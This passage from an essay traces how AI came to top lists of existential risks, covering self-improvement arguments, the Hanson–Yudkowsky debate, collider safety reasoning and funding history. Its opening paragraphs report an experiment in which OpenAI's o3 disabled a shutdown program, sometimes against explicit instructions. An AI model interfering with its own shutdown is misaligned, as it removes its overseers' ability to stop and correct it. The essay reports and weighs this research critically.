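Another experiment came closer to Omohundro's idea. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown program, sometimes even after being explicitly told to let it run. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the test and found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over the problems.

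These results bear on the third step because they show that a system may interfere with its own shutdown when shutdown would keep it from finishing a task, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. They also support Omohundro's proviso, since a clearer instruction was apparently enough to counteract the tendency in these models. They provide no evidence on whether a machine could defeat human defences or improve itself very quickly.

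### Too little time to correct mistakes

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents. The fourth argument is that with AI they might not get the chance:

1. People will eventually build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine will design a better one, which will design a better one still.
3. These steps will be fast, because computers work much faster than brains.
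4. A mistake in the first machine's goals could therefore be beyond correction before anyone had noticed it.

Chalmers examined the first two steps and found that the argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the latest machine is over 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

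Chalmers thought the thesis was plausible. He observed that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing important. The example is suggestive, but the computer Turing designed was not more intelligent than he was. Chalmers expected that if anything stopped the process, it would probably be a decision by people or machines not to continue. The premises he defended allowed decades for each step after human-level AI, which would leave plenty of time to notice a mistake, although he thought years would not be unreasonable.

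Yudkowsky's example of a faster process was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one new fission on average, and grows if it causes more than one. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and the 57th layer took this average past one. When Fermi withdrew the last control rod far enough the next day, the average reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not been delayed by several seconds.

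The reactor took years of research but then ran extremely fast, which illustrates the editors' distinction between when AI arrives and how quickly it changes afterwards. Yudkowsky also stressed that an improvement that leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements is very different from one that leads to 1.0006, though the numbers are almost the same.

The story also somewhat weakens his argument. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer would bring the reactor to the threshold, and he approached it in small steps with an emergency rod ready. Nobody can calculate the corresponding number for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still treated the returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence as a set of open questions. The reactor therefore shows that a sudden change can follow gradual research, but it does not show how likely one is.

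Hanson doubted that one machine could far outpace the rest of the world, and debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. The exchange was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson accepted that innovations often improve one another, but pointed out that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three that had changed the growth rate of the whole world: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Industry made Britain rich, but no single factory took over the world, because other people copied the machines, traded for the products and hired away the engineers. If AI developed in the same way, many firms and countries would advance more or less together, and a single badly built system would face many others nearly as capable.

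Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human species. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', and humans reached the important thresholds only slightly earlier on an evolutionary timescale, but they ended up with all the technology. Chimpanzees, however, couldn't read human plans or buy human tools, whereas an AI company could read a rival's plans and buy its tools. Yudkowsky's single example was better for showing what happens when abilities differ greatly, but Hanson had better evidence about how inventions spread among people of similar ability.

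The disagreement matters because it determines what sort of safety measure could work. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

| Strategy | Who has to act | When it could work against dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everybody, with no exceptions | Almost never, since one defector is enough to defeat it |
| Majoritarian | Most voters, legislators or countries | If a few dangerous AIs can do only limited damage |
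| Local | One group with enough skill and money | If the first powerful AI is safe and can stop dangerous ones |

Vaccination is a majoritarian strategy, because it can end an epidemic even if some people refuse. If Hanson was right, laws that made most developers careful might also be enough for AI, but they would not be enough if the first superintelligence could destroy humanity by itself. Yudkowsky therefore concentrated on a local strategy of making the first superintelligence a Friendly one. He thought it much easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about worldwide political change.

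A drawback of a local strategy is that several groups may each decide they must be first. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent very advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would only make another country more likely to develop it first. Such a race would leave too little time for careful design.

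Goertzel's essay is the best-known criticism of the argument as a whole. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the view that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He said he had never found a clear written argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims:

- Very few of all possible minds would be friendly to humans.
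- Human values are fragile, so a machine whose values were only roughly right would soon drift away from them.
- Rapid self-improvement is fairly likely once a machine reaches a certain level.
- If a machine without a provably safe design improves itself rapidly, it will probably end up with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible and was much less persuaded by the others. He thought rapid self-improvement was very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He thought this would leave time to study artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to use experiments to decide what to do next. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical system safe, because a proof would need an exact definition of safety and he expected any powerful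 system with realistic computing resources to be partly unpredictable.

Goertzel was not a neutral judge, since the Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog and some of its supporters had told him that his work was equivalent to killing everyone. He accepted that AI, like nanotechnology and biotechnology, could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he rejected the claim that this was likely, and was more worried about cruel people using early AI systems. According to him, Hanson, Kurzweil and even Bostrom also rejected the Scary Idea. Someone could therefore put AI among the greatest hazards and still consider Yudkowsky's circle far too pessimistic.

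The best reply to Goertzel is that precautions against a sudden change would still work if the change turned out to be slow, but not the other way around. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a car can safely cross a bridge built for trucks. This is a good reason to start research on the harder case, but a weaker reason to stop all other work until somebody has a proof, especially if Goertzel was right that no proof is possible.

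### A hazard that could remove the others

Yudkowsky called his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and he chose the word "positive" deliberately. The fifth argument explains why:

1. A Friendly superintelligence could solve most problems that creative thought or the rearrangement of matter can solve, including most other threats to humanity.
2. Success against another hazard does not have this effect. Abolishing nuclear weapons, for example, would do nothing about engineered pathogens.
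3. AI is therefore more important than its danger alone would suggest, and it makes sense to deal with it first.

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky described smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of humanity's most dangerous period and also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". This is the plainest statement in the five catalogues that AI ranks first. But it is one contributor's opinion, and it covers enhanced human minds as well as machines, although he expected machines to arrive first.

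The second premise is slightly too strong. Yudkowsky conceded that making people more intelligent would help with both AI and other technologies, but he doubted that doing so would be any easier or safer. A larger difficulty is that the pace of safety research is unknown, which was also a problem for Bostrom's 2002 advice to develop superintelligence early. Suppose all the other hazards together have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Delaying superintelligence for fifty years then means accepting about a 5% risk of extinction from them. The delay is clearly worthwhile if research during those years would reduce the chance of a fatal AI mistake from 30% to 20%, but it does more harm than good if the reduction would be only to 28%.

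All these numbers are invented, and nobody in 2008 had better ones. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky doubted that people could halt a technology, and asked only which technologies they might speed up or slow down. Goertzel shared this doubt but wanted AI developed sooner. He suspected that advanced AI was humanity's best hope of surviving the century, and objected that people whom it might have cured would die during any delay.

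### Why cosmic rays can't help with AI

None of the five arguments yields a probability. Physicists who study accelerator disasters are in a much better position, as Frank Wilczek explained in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic. He gave two general reasons for reassurance. The first is that a proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider involves less energy than a dried pea gains by falling one centimetre. The second is that cosmic rays have done no known harm on Earth or beyond it, since astronomers have never seen an unexplained catastrophe elsewhere. Wilczek credited the second argument to several people, including Martin Rees, who had worked on it in the 1980s, long before he wrote his own catalogue.

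Some simple statistics show how a harmless record limits a risk. If something has happened N times without disaster, then with 95% confidence the chance of disaster each time is below about 3 divided by N. A billion harmless collisions would put the chance below 3 in a billion. The rule works only if the past cases were at least as dangerous as the new one, and if people would know about any failures. Cosmic rays meet both conditions fairly well. They are more energetic than the beams in accelerators, and they strike stars and moons that astronomers can still see. (The match isn't perfect, which is why Leslie and Bostrom both looked for gaps in the argument.)

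Superintelligence has no comparable record because, as far as anyone knows, nature has never produced it. Ordinary AI systems have run billions of times without causing human extinction, but they fail the first condition because they are less powerful than the machine people worry about, whereas cosmic rays are more powerful than the accelerator. In the story of the tanks, the researchers likewise could learn nothing about the next setting from a perfect record in the first. One AI system is also a poor guide to another. Yudkowsky suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

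The closest thing to a natural experiment for AI is the appearance of humans, which went badly for many other species. But a single case can't set a useful upper or lower limit on the risk, and humans have an evolutionary history that no machine will share.

If other civilisations had built machines that take solar systems apart, astronomers might have noticed. Seeing none is reassuring only if many civilisations have built superintelligences, and possibly none has. Wilczek thought one of the more plausible explanations for the lack of any sign of other civilisations was that advanced technology inevitably leads to a runaway catastrophe.

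Wilczek also warned that neither of his reassurances necessarily applies to other new technologies, and he singled out capable autonomous robots and things that can copy themselves, including artificial organisms. On this point AI resembles an engineered pathogen or a nanomachine more than a strangelet, so the lack of a natural limit doesn't make it unique. Yudkowsky wrote that the lack of such limits makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". That is reasonable for someone who already finds some of the five arguments convincing, but to someone who rejects them all, it only means that nobody can prove the danger is small.

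## Why AI rose to the top of the list

Among specialists, AI rose earlier than the familiar account suggests. It was fourth on Bostrom's list in 2002 and joint first in the Oxford poll of 2008, and after that its rank varied depending on who was asked. Attention to it grew steadily after 2008. A cause that began in 2010 might explain that attention, but it can't explain the high ranking AI already had in 2008.

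| Year | Where AI stood | Events that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Fourth of Bostrom's eleven bangs | |
| 2003–04 | Minor in Rees's book, set aside in Posner's | Drexler and Smalley argue about nanotechnology; Drexler plays down grey goo |
| 2006 | Second in a talk by Bostrom | Larger gifts to the Singularity Institute begin |
| 2008 | Joint first in the Oxford poll | Yudkowsky's chapter appears; physicists review the Large Hadron Collider |
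| 2009–10 | | LessWrong starts; Bostrom begins a book on existential risk; DeepMind starts |
| 2011 | Second among LessWrong readers | IBM's Watson wins a television quiz |
| 2012 | Third among LessWrong readers | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest |
| 2014 | Third on Sandberg's list | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |

The 2006 entry comes from IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Bostrom gave the talk at the first Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute hosted at Stanford. He ranked nanotechnological weapons first among the bangs, badly programmed superintelligence second and the shutdown of a simulation third, with nuclear war after them. He also suggested considering research on Friendly AI, along with asteroid surveys and disease monitoring. He had not proposed such research in 2002, so AI had become more prominent in his proposed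 actions as well as in his ranking.

Bostrom said his criterion for the list was "to some extent arbitrary", and he seems to have adjusted the order to his audience. A few months earlier, *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006) had covered the same hazards for business leaders in the World Economic Forum's annual magazine. It began with the familiar dangers of designer pathogens, accelerators, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and ended with a single question about self-improving computers. He placed AI near the top of the later list, which he presented to people who had come to hear about AI. Its rise from fourth place to second is small enough that the difference in audience might account for all of it.

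### Nanotechnology lost ground, but late

AI could have risen up the lists without anyone becoming more worried about it, if the hazards above it fell. If so, those hazards should have fallen soon after somebody answered the fears about them. Nanotechnology is the best test because Bostrom ranked it above AI in both 2002 and 2006.

The best-known attack on the idea of molecular assemblers appeared in December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. The journalist Rudy Baum introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers.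 He said his machines would hold whole reactive molecules in the right positions and let them react by ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do in a cell.

Smalley focused on the enzymes. He wrote that known enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make something like meat or bone but not steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that he meant a factory with computers and conveyors and no living parts. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler could control very few reactions this way.

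Neither man had an experiment to settle the matter. Smalley was right that the person proposing a machine should show that its chemistry works, but his doubts about the length of the list did not prove that an assembler was impossible. Someone who accepted his argument should have lowered their estimate of the risk from both nanotechnological weapons and grey goo.

Drexler himself then stopped treating grey goo as a serious worry. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator needs. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought physics allowed it. He wished he had described the technology from the start as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber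 feet. He now thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use the technology.

That change of mind lowers the risk of an accident but not the risk from the weapons. Both Bostrom in 2002 and the conference participants in 2008 rated accidents well below weapons. The weapons came first in Bostrom's 2006 talk and tied for first in the poll, nearly five years after Smalley's letters. In an interview with Andersen (2012), Bostrom still named both advanced nanotechnology and machine intelligence as examples of the biggest existential risks.

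Nanotechnology's decline is first visible in 2011, when the technology tied for last among LessWrong readers. The decline helps explain why AI no longer had an equal among the speculative technologies, but it came too late to explain how AI had caught up with nanotechnology.

The decline may be partly due to a change in what "nanotechnology" meant. Drexler complained in 2003 that the word had become a label for all sorts of current research, and he had begun calling his own goal molecular manufacturing. Smalley, who championed the current research, worried that talk of disasters would reduce public support for it, so scientists doing that research had good reason to distance themselves from assemblers. Nobody built an assembler, either, and the lack of progress made it hard to stay afraid of them.

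### Colliders were never above AI

Physics disasters fell too, and the work that lowered them was much more thorough. But they were eighth on Bostrom's list and AI was fourth, so their fall did not raise AI's rank.

The main reassurance about colliders also came before that list. In 1999, before the Brookhaven collider started running, four physicists examined whether it could create a black hole or a strangelet, or trigger a collapse of the vacuum. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the machine. A panel reached a similar conclusion about CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2003, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed it shortly before that collider started up.

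Ellis and colleagues estimated that each of the collider's two largest detectors would record about 10^17 proton collisions over its planned lifetime. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least as much energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is equivalent to running the whole experiment about 100,000 times. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates would probably fly straight through the planet, while something made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. So they also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects and have survived.

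Our survival so far doesn't show that disasters that would destroy the Earth are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe one. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If vacuum collapse often destroyed whole regions of space, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that particle accelerators were at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, and so put the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

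*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* alleges a fundamental error in their argument. One complaint is that the physicists' conservative argument supports a factor of only ten, not the thousand that Tegmark and Bostrom used. If that were the only mistake, the limit would become 1 in 10 billion a year, which is still tiny.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general difficulty, which is that a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is:

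- Argument sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion = about 1 in a billion
- Argument flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in a million

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw was if anything optimistic, judging by how often journals retract papers. A second, independent argument reduces the problem, and the collider had several. Even without a second argument, the 5% that the conference participants gave to AI that summer is about 50,000 times as high.

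The decline of other hazards explains AI's rise much better in Rees's work than in Bostrom's. Grey goo and particle accelerators had almost disappeared from Rees's 2008 foreword, so AI ranked higher even though he gave it no more weight than before.

### Counting only extinction

The hazard AI overtook on Bostrom's lists was nuclear war, which ranked second in 2002 and below AI in 2006. In both of his 2006 pieces, he gave as the reason that existing arsenals probably couldn't cause human extinction. Future arms races might produce larger ones. Nobody had answered the fear of nuclear war as physicists had answered the fear of colliders, but it ranked lower because Bostrom was asking whether it would kill everyone.

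If focusing on extinction moved AI up the list, authors who counted only extinction should have ranked it higher than authors who counted any great disaster, even in the same year. They mostly did, as shown by the contrast between Bostrom and Rees and by the results at different thresholds in the 2008 poll.

The ethical argument for setting the bar so high became more common over the period. Beard and Torres describe a second wave of existential-risk studies that grew up after 2009 around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. To see what this does to a ranking, compare a 10% chance that a disaster kills a billion people with a 1% chance that another kills all seven billion:

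| Whose lives count | 10% chance of a billion deaths | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 100 million | 70 million |
| Also 500 trillion future people | 100 million | 5 trillion |

The numbers are expected losses. The 500 trillion is the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of how many people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. The first disaster has no extra loss because it leaves survivors and humanity recovers. It is slightly worse than the other disaster if only living people are counted, but its loss is tiny by comparison once future people are included.

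This explanation fits the dates for Bostrom, who introduced his definition in the paper that ranked AI fourth. It explains later changes less well. Leslie was already writing about extinction in 1996 without singling out AI, and in 2014 Sandberg ranked nuclear war first on a list of threats to human existence.

Bostrom also widened the time frame by asking what might cause an existential disaster at any time, which favours hazards that don't exist yet. He told the 2006 audience that nanotechnological weapons couldn't kill anyone yet because none existed, and that his list didn't necessarily show the greatest risks "right now".

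### A chapter that grew into a book

More detailed arguments could also have persuaded people to rank AI higher. If so, its rank should have risen after those arguments appeared, and risen most among the people who knew them best.

The shift toward AI is clearest in Bostrom's work. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009 and found the AI chapter "getting out of hand". The dangers of self-improving machines were a much bigger subject than he had expected, so the chapter became a research project and then, in 2014, *Superintelligence*. The Future of Humanity Institute had worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years, but in 2011 and 2012 it hired two technical researchers on AI safety.

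Sandberg worked at the institute throughout and admits that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, but the dates are easy to check and they support him. He writes that AI was among the risks that most concerned the institute well before it became a core part of the research. The dates also show that Bostrom ranked AI high in 2002, when he gave 89 words of support for the ranking, and made the detailed argument later.

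Sandberg says the institute's members looked for neglected questions where their extra effort would do the most good, so their choice of subject isn't a ranking of hazards. A philosopher without a laboratory can make some progress on what goals a machine should have, but less on how to detect a new virus.

The arguments had mixed success among other readers. The Asilomar panel was still sceptical after hearing them, and even among LessWrong readers, who knew them well, most voted for a hazard other than AI. The survey question reduced the vote for AI, but if detailed arguments alone were enough to put AI first, they should have done so among LessWrong readers.

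### DeepMind, Watson and the image contest

Three events in the early 2010s made powerful AI seem closer. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In autumn 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

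All of this happened too late to affect the 2008 poll or Bostrom's decision to start his book. His institute held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. Hassabis spoke there for what was then a new company, and according to Sandberg, participants could already read an early draft of *Superintelligence*. Until then, people had been impressed mostly by forecasts of progress, such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

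The first of these successes did not push AI up the lists either. AI lost votes among LessWrong readers between 2011 and 2012. The image contest may have been too recent or too technical for most of them to consider.

The explanation fits people who had kept away from the subject much better. Machines that could see and hear changed the minds of many of Selman's colleagues, and Rees came to cite DeepMind's victory at Go. They had all doubted that the technology was coming, so evidence that it was would be expected to persuade them without a new argument about goals.

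AI also progressed faster than nanotechnology. Both were hypothetical in 2008, but over the next few years only AI produced working systems that anybody could watch on television.

### Money followed the ranking

People and institutions can sustain a concern whether or not it is justified. If money put AI at the top of the list, its rank should have risen after its funding increased, and well-funded organisations should have been paying for AI work.

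The Singularity Institute had about $32,000 in the bank at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of its tax filings. Bostrom had ranked AI fourth more than two years earlier, citing Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was working on his chapters for the Oxford volume in 2005, and donations did not grow noticeably until 2006. In 2007 three people gave a total of $323,000: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The institute took in roughly $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the institute's later figures.

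| Year | Revenue | Of which donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $756,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $664,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,006,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $1,329,000 | $702,000 |

These are small sums. The best year in the table brought in less than half of the $3.9 million a year that NASA was spending on asteroids when Posner called that amount far too little. But these sums were enough to pay a few people to think full time about the hazard from AI, which no other group was doing.

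The Future of Humanity Institute had more general backing. James Martin, an author and businessman, gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that a small portion of it paid for Bostrom's new institute. Money was still short. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and about $711,000 for the year from October 2008. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to do less relevant research to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first major project, which was on human enhancement. So the available grants favoured work on other subjects when the institute's conference participants ranked AI joint first.

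Even donors who accepted the argument did not always fund work on AI risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) published a blog post whose author saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Jaan Tallinn, another early funder of work on AI risk, did not help found the Cambridge centre until 2012. That year the Oxford Martin School stopped directly funding Bostrom's institute and new donors took over, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

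After that, money and attention reinforced each other. Effective altruists compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and Beard and Torres write that many longtermists chose AI because it was neglected and tractable, without necessarily thinking it the likeliest catastrophe. Nuclear security and climate change already had far more people working on them. A researcher who moved to AI for this reason could then write papers, attend conferences and train students on the subject, and to a newcomer, researchers in the field would seem to consider AI the greatest danger.

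Beard and Torres also suggest that some people may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear that funding would go elsewhere. Such silence would tend to make agreement look wider than it was, but they offer no example, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

LessWrong played a similar role without much money. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with the Oxford institute's support. From 2009, LessWrong gave Yudkowsky's essays a large regular readership. Judging by the surveys, the site spread familiarity with the argument faster than agreement with it.

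### Transhumanist origins

Beard and Torres argue that the field's founders came to worry about AI because they were transhumanists, a motive that the money doesn't account for. They hoped for a future of enhanced people and intelligent machines, perhaps spread across the galaxy, and so came to ask what might prevent it. Much of the danger turned out to come from the same technologies that were supposed to bring that future about. After focusing on the benefits of AI and nanotechnology in the 1990s, the community gradually began to see the harms.

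Bostrom's history fits the view that transhumanism helped move AI to the top of the list. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) traces *Superintelligence* to ideas he met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. Rees and Posner, who came from outside the movement, ranked AI lower, which also fits this view.

Two later histories give the origin different weight. Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) is much more critical of transhumanism and longtermism, and links the recent sense that the worst dangers lie ahead to technologies that became prominent around the turn of the century. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) begins far earlier, with the Enlightenment thinkers who first understood that humanity could disappear for good and that nothing would replace what it valued. In Moynihan's account, transhumanism came late but supplied much of the interest in humanity's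 potential that Bostrom built into his definition.

The transhumanist account explains the choice of hazards better than their order. Transhumanists hoped for nanotechnology at least as much as for AI, and Bostrom's 2002 paper, which began as a talk to a nanotechnology organisation, listed nanotechnology first. The account does not explain why AI outlasted nanotechnology as a concern. It also leaves open whether people who hope for a technology will come to fear it. Kurzweil came from the same movement and remained an optimist, and Yudkowsky began as one. People outside the movement, such as I. J. Good in 1965, had also raised the danger of AI before transhumanism existed in its modern form.

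A worry can have an odd origin and still be correct. Beard and Torres write that the narrow values behind the first wave do not necessarily undermine the truth of its claims. They also recount how Manhattan Project scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the consequences of the bomb they had helped to build. Their work on the bomb explains why these scientists worried about nuclear weapons before most other people did, but it is not evidence that the weapons were harmless.

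But the physicists feared a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, so outsiders could judge the danger for themselves. In 2008, outsiders had no comparable evidence about superintelligence, so the shared background of the people who feared it is a fair reason to give their agreement less weight. That background has no bearing, however, on whether a machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous.
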